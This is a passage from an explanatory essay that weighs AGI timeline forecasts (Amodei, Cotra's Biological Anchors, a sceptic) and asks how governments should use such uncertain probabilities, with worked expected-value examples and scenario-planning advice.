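| Target that a judge could settle | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Open data and code | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Stated uncertainty | No | Partly | Partly |
| Success on new data | No | No, the growth inputs failed | No |
| Independent replication | No | No | No |
| Observation that would count against it | Yes, the deadline | Partly | Only AGI itself |

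The main strength of Amodei's prediction is its clear deadline. Its threshold, "Nobel laureate level", is less clear, since prizes usually reward a discovery rather than a test score. In 2024 he had written that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which no outcome could refute, because "could" is compatible with any date. Anthropic made a bolder claim in March 2025, when it told the US government that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Sarma and colleagues say that Amodei reaffirmed his timeline in January 2026, but the new window closes as much as a year after the company's. METR has since examined Anthropic's rate of progress, which is valuable, but it did not reproduce the forecast.

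Biological Anchors is more open, since outsiders could identify which growth rates had turned out wrong. It also gave a probability distribution, though the distribution was too narrow. But Sarma and colleagues say nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model. It forecasts transformative AI, which would be obvious in retrospect but hard to date to a particular year.

Cotra's forecast meets more of the requirements than Amodei's, but Amodei's could turn out to be more accurate. If it does, outsiders will learn that he was right but not much about why. Other forecasters have already learned from Cotra's errors which input deserved more attention.

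The sceptic at least states a probability, which Amodei does not. If the sceptic defines AGI as AI that matches people at learning from a few examples, working reliably and coping with new situations, each criterion is reasonable but still needs a test. As evidence, the sceptic cites METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which the best AI systems then scored below 30%. Anyone can check both results, but no calculation links them to the sceptic's probability of 0.1%.

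The second fact was soon out of date. Sarma and colleagues report that by 20 February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%. Elsewhere, their report still lists ARC-AGI-2 among the benchmarks where leading models remain well below expert level, so even careful reviewers can have trouble keeping up. The sceptic could still be right about 2032, but should now be less confident, because one of the facts supporting the claim no longer holds.

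The 0.1% also leaves too little room for error. Suppose the sceptic is 95% sure of the argument and would give AGI a 10% chance if the argument were wrong. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%,

which is six times the stated maximum. To keep the total below 0.1%, the sceptic would have to be almost certain of the argument, or think AGI very unlikely even without it. Confident claims that AGI will arrive by a given year have the same problem in reverse.

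### Should governments ignore such probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on forecasts of this quality. Their essay is about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but much of the argument also applies to dates for AGI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by the record of similar past events, by a reliable theory, or by personal judgement backed by a good track record. They find that all three fail for extinction, because it has no close precedent, nobody has an adequate theory of it, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to such a different event.

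The estimates also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, the middle half of the experts gave AI between a 0.25% and a 12% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave it 1% or less.

The essay argues that track records can't settle who is right about very rare events. In its example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They answer separate sets of questions on events of every likelihood. The essay calculates that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the forecaster without this limit would get the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

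This part of the argument is much weaker for AGI, because the disputed probabilities are not so small. Suppose two forecasters answer the same independent questions about AI milestones, and each milestone has a 30% chance of happening. One always says 30% and the other always says 10%. After about 45 questions, the first has a 95% chance of having a better logarithmic score. AI milestones are not fully independent, so a real test would need more questions, but not millions. Such a test still wouldn't prove that skill at forecasting milestones carries over to forecasting AGI.

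Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that when a government restricts people's freedom, it has to justify this to those who lose out, such as companies that benefit from openly released AI models, and that a guess isn't enough. They don't object to forecasting in research or to private decisions based on it. So their case is strongest against burdensome restrictions, and much weaker against a government that hires experts to test AI systems.

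Critics reply that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small enough to ignore. This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the political argument that whoever wants to restrict others has the burden of proof. People can disagree about who has that burden even if they agree on every probability.

### When a rough estimate is enough

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 units if AGI arrived by the end of 2031. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected benefit is 20*p*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 5%. In general, the threshold is the cost divided by the loss averted.

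Earlier estimates of this chance vary widely. Davidson's method, using his central estimate of the first-year chance, gives 1.3% for the next five years. On Metaculus' harder question, the median forecast as of October 2026 was November 2030, which implies a chance of more than 50% by the end of 2031. The next table compares this range with three thresholds.

| Cost of the precaution | Loss averted | Pays if the chance exceeds | Does the range settle it? |
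|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% | Yes, the precaution pays |
| 1 | 20 | 5% | No |
| 16 | 20 | 80% | Yes, the precaution doesn't pay, unless the chance is far above even |

Even the lowest estimate justifies the cheapest precaution, so arguing about the date is a waste of time in that case. Better evidence could change the decision about the middle precaution, and a government that wants to know where more forecasting research would help should look for choices like this.

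Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that policymakers don't have to ask experts for probabilities, even if expert guesses are the best evidence available. For example, they could ask only whether the chance of an outcome is clearly above 5%, clearly below it, or too uncertain to say. Experts can answer this more easily than they can give an exact figure, and their answers make disagreements that matter easier to see.

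The calculation also depends on how well the precaution works. If it averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. Sarma and colleagues make the related complaint that when a forecast gives an event a 20% chance, decision-makers still can't tell whether anything they do would change the odds. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the timeline would change under different policies.

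The method fails when the possible loss is enormous. If a precaution costs 1 and could avert a loss of a million, it is worth taking at any probability above one in a million, and no evidence about AGI can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten million. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any level of spending. Precautions can also do harm that is hard to measure. Badly designed rules, for example, may protect large companies from smaller rivals or deter useful research.

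### Do plans exist that work for any date?

If a forecast can't settle a choice, titotal advises looking for plans that would still work if the predicted date were off by many years, and avoiding plans that would then go badly wrong. People who defend flawed models as practical guides reply that such robust plans may not exist. Someone who expects AGI in three years might take a government job now, while someone who expects it in thirty might first spend a decade becoming an expert. Doing a little of both could be a poor plan in either case.

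Both sides can be right, depending on the payoffs. Here are some invented ones:

| Plan | Value if AGI comes early | Value if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for early AGI | 10 | 2 |
| Prepare only for late AGI | 0 | 8 |
| A good compromise | 6 | 6 |
| A poor compromise | 3 | 3 |

The good compromise has the highest expected value whenever the chance of early AGI is between 25% and 50%, so a planner needs only a rough estimate. The poor compromise never has the highest expected value, so if it is the only compromise available, the planner should prepare for early AGI when the chance of it is above 37.5% and for late AGI when that chance is below 37.5%. A flawed forecast might then be better than none. A very cautious planner might still choose the poor compromise, because its worst result is 3, compared with 2 and 0 for the specialised plans.

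Defenders of flawed models also point out that many of the changes people make because of short timelines are easy to reverse. A student who leaves university for a job in AI safety can usually return. This is a good argument for cheap, reversible steps, but not for spending all one's savings or passing a law that would be hard to repeal. They add that most people have done nothing to prepare for AGI, so doing too little may be a more common mistake than doing too much. That may be true, but it is no reason to trust a particular date.

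### Forecasts as planning scenarios

Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts mainly to decide which futures to prepare for, as defence planners do. They divide policies by how much they depend on the date. Expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international cooperation would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But aggressive near-term safety rules make sense only if timelines are short, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if they are long. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions openly, so that officials know which policies to reconsider when the evidence changes.

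They also match each kind of policy to a different signal. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses and falling wages. But governments would have to prepare that help in advance, since changes to unemployment insurance and retraining can take years to legislate.

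Planning with scenarios still requires probabilities. No government can prepare fully for every plausible future, so it needs at least a rough idea of which ones deserve the most money.

Governments may also ignore the signals they have chosen to watch. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering policy, such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Yet they advise against automatic responses, because people often dispute what a milestone means when it arrives. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and that no single milestone dramatically changed policy. A trigger that only starts a review could easily leave policy unchanged too. A government could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand who must carry out the review, how soon, and which policies it must cover.

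Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if AGI arrived within one to four years, as some laboratory leaders expect. They conclude that governments should start immediately with the measures they can complete quickly.
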